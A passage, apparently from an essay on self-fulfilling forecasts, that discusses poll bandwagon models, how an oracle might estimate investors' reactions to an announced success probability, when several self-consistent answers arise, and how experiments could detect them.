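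A causal model can estimate reactions to announcements that nobody has made. Cukierman (1986), in *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls*, derives a bandwagon effect from voters' information:

1. Voters care about a candidate's position and ability, but only some of them know how able the candidates are.
2. The others see that a candidate is ahead in a poll. This could mean that informed voters think the candidate is able, or that public opinion has moved towards the candidate's position.
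3. They can't tell which, so they reasonably attribute part of the lead to ability, and some of them switch to the candidate.

The reaction in this model depends on how many voters are uninformed and how much public opinion usually shifts. A pollster who knew these quantities could calculate the response to any poll figure. Lammers and colleagues found that less knowledgeable voters tend to follow the leader, which fits the model. They also found that some voters switch to the underdog out of concern for fairness. The model omits these voters, so it could get even the sign of the slope wrong.

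The oracle could start building a causal model for the founder's case by asking each investor how high the announced probability would have to be before she invested, and then construct g from the answers. But each investor's cut-off depends on what she expects the others to do, and she can say she would invest without committing any money. The oracle could also use records of similar companies, although it would have to decide which companies count as similar. The founder's own company will provide only one announcement and one yes-or-no outcome. Heitzig assumes that estimates of every reaction are available, and Bengio and colleagues' Scaffold needs them too. For a single startup, those estimates would depend mostly on the causal model.

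### Where several answers are likely, and how to test for them

Having several self-consistent answers is most likely to matter when each reader gains by doing what the others do, many readers change their minds at about the same predicted number, and readers have little other information. Bank runs and funding rounds can meet all these conditions. A close election might have several self-consistent probabilities of winning, but only if the bandwagon effect outweighs the underdog effect. For most polls about policies and most medical risk scores, the evidence and the direction in which people usually respond make widely separated answers unlikely.

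Two well-chosen announcements can show that there are several self-consistent answers, even if the rest of the curve is unknown. Suppose announcing p is too optimistic, so g(p) < p, and announcing some higher number r is too pessimistic, so g(r) > r. If g is continuous, it must cross the diagonal below p, between p and r, and above r, so there are at least three self-consistent answers.

The earlier investors mostly had cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.6. Announcing 0.4 led to an actual probability of 0.1, and announcing 0.6 led to 0.9, so twenty comparable companies for each announcement would usually be enough to show that both were wrong. For the founder's curve, about 220 companies would be enough to show that 0.4 is too high, but confirming the small gap between 0.8 and 0.9 would take more than 20,000.

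Investors don't need that precision. If the oracle told a hundred companies like hers 0.1 and another hundred 0.9, the experimenters could measure each group's success rate to within about six percentage points. If both predictions proved roughly right, the oracle would have a real choice between them, whether or not 0.9 was exactly self-consistent. The experiment would hurt the first group, since about 10 of those companies would succeed, compared with about 40 if the oracle had said nothing.
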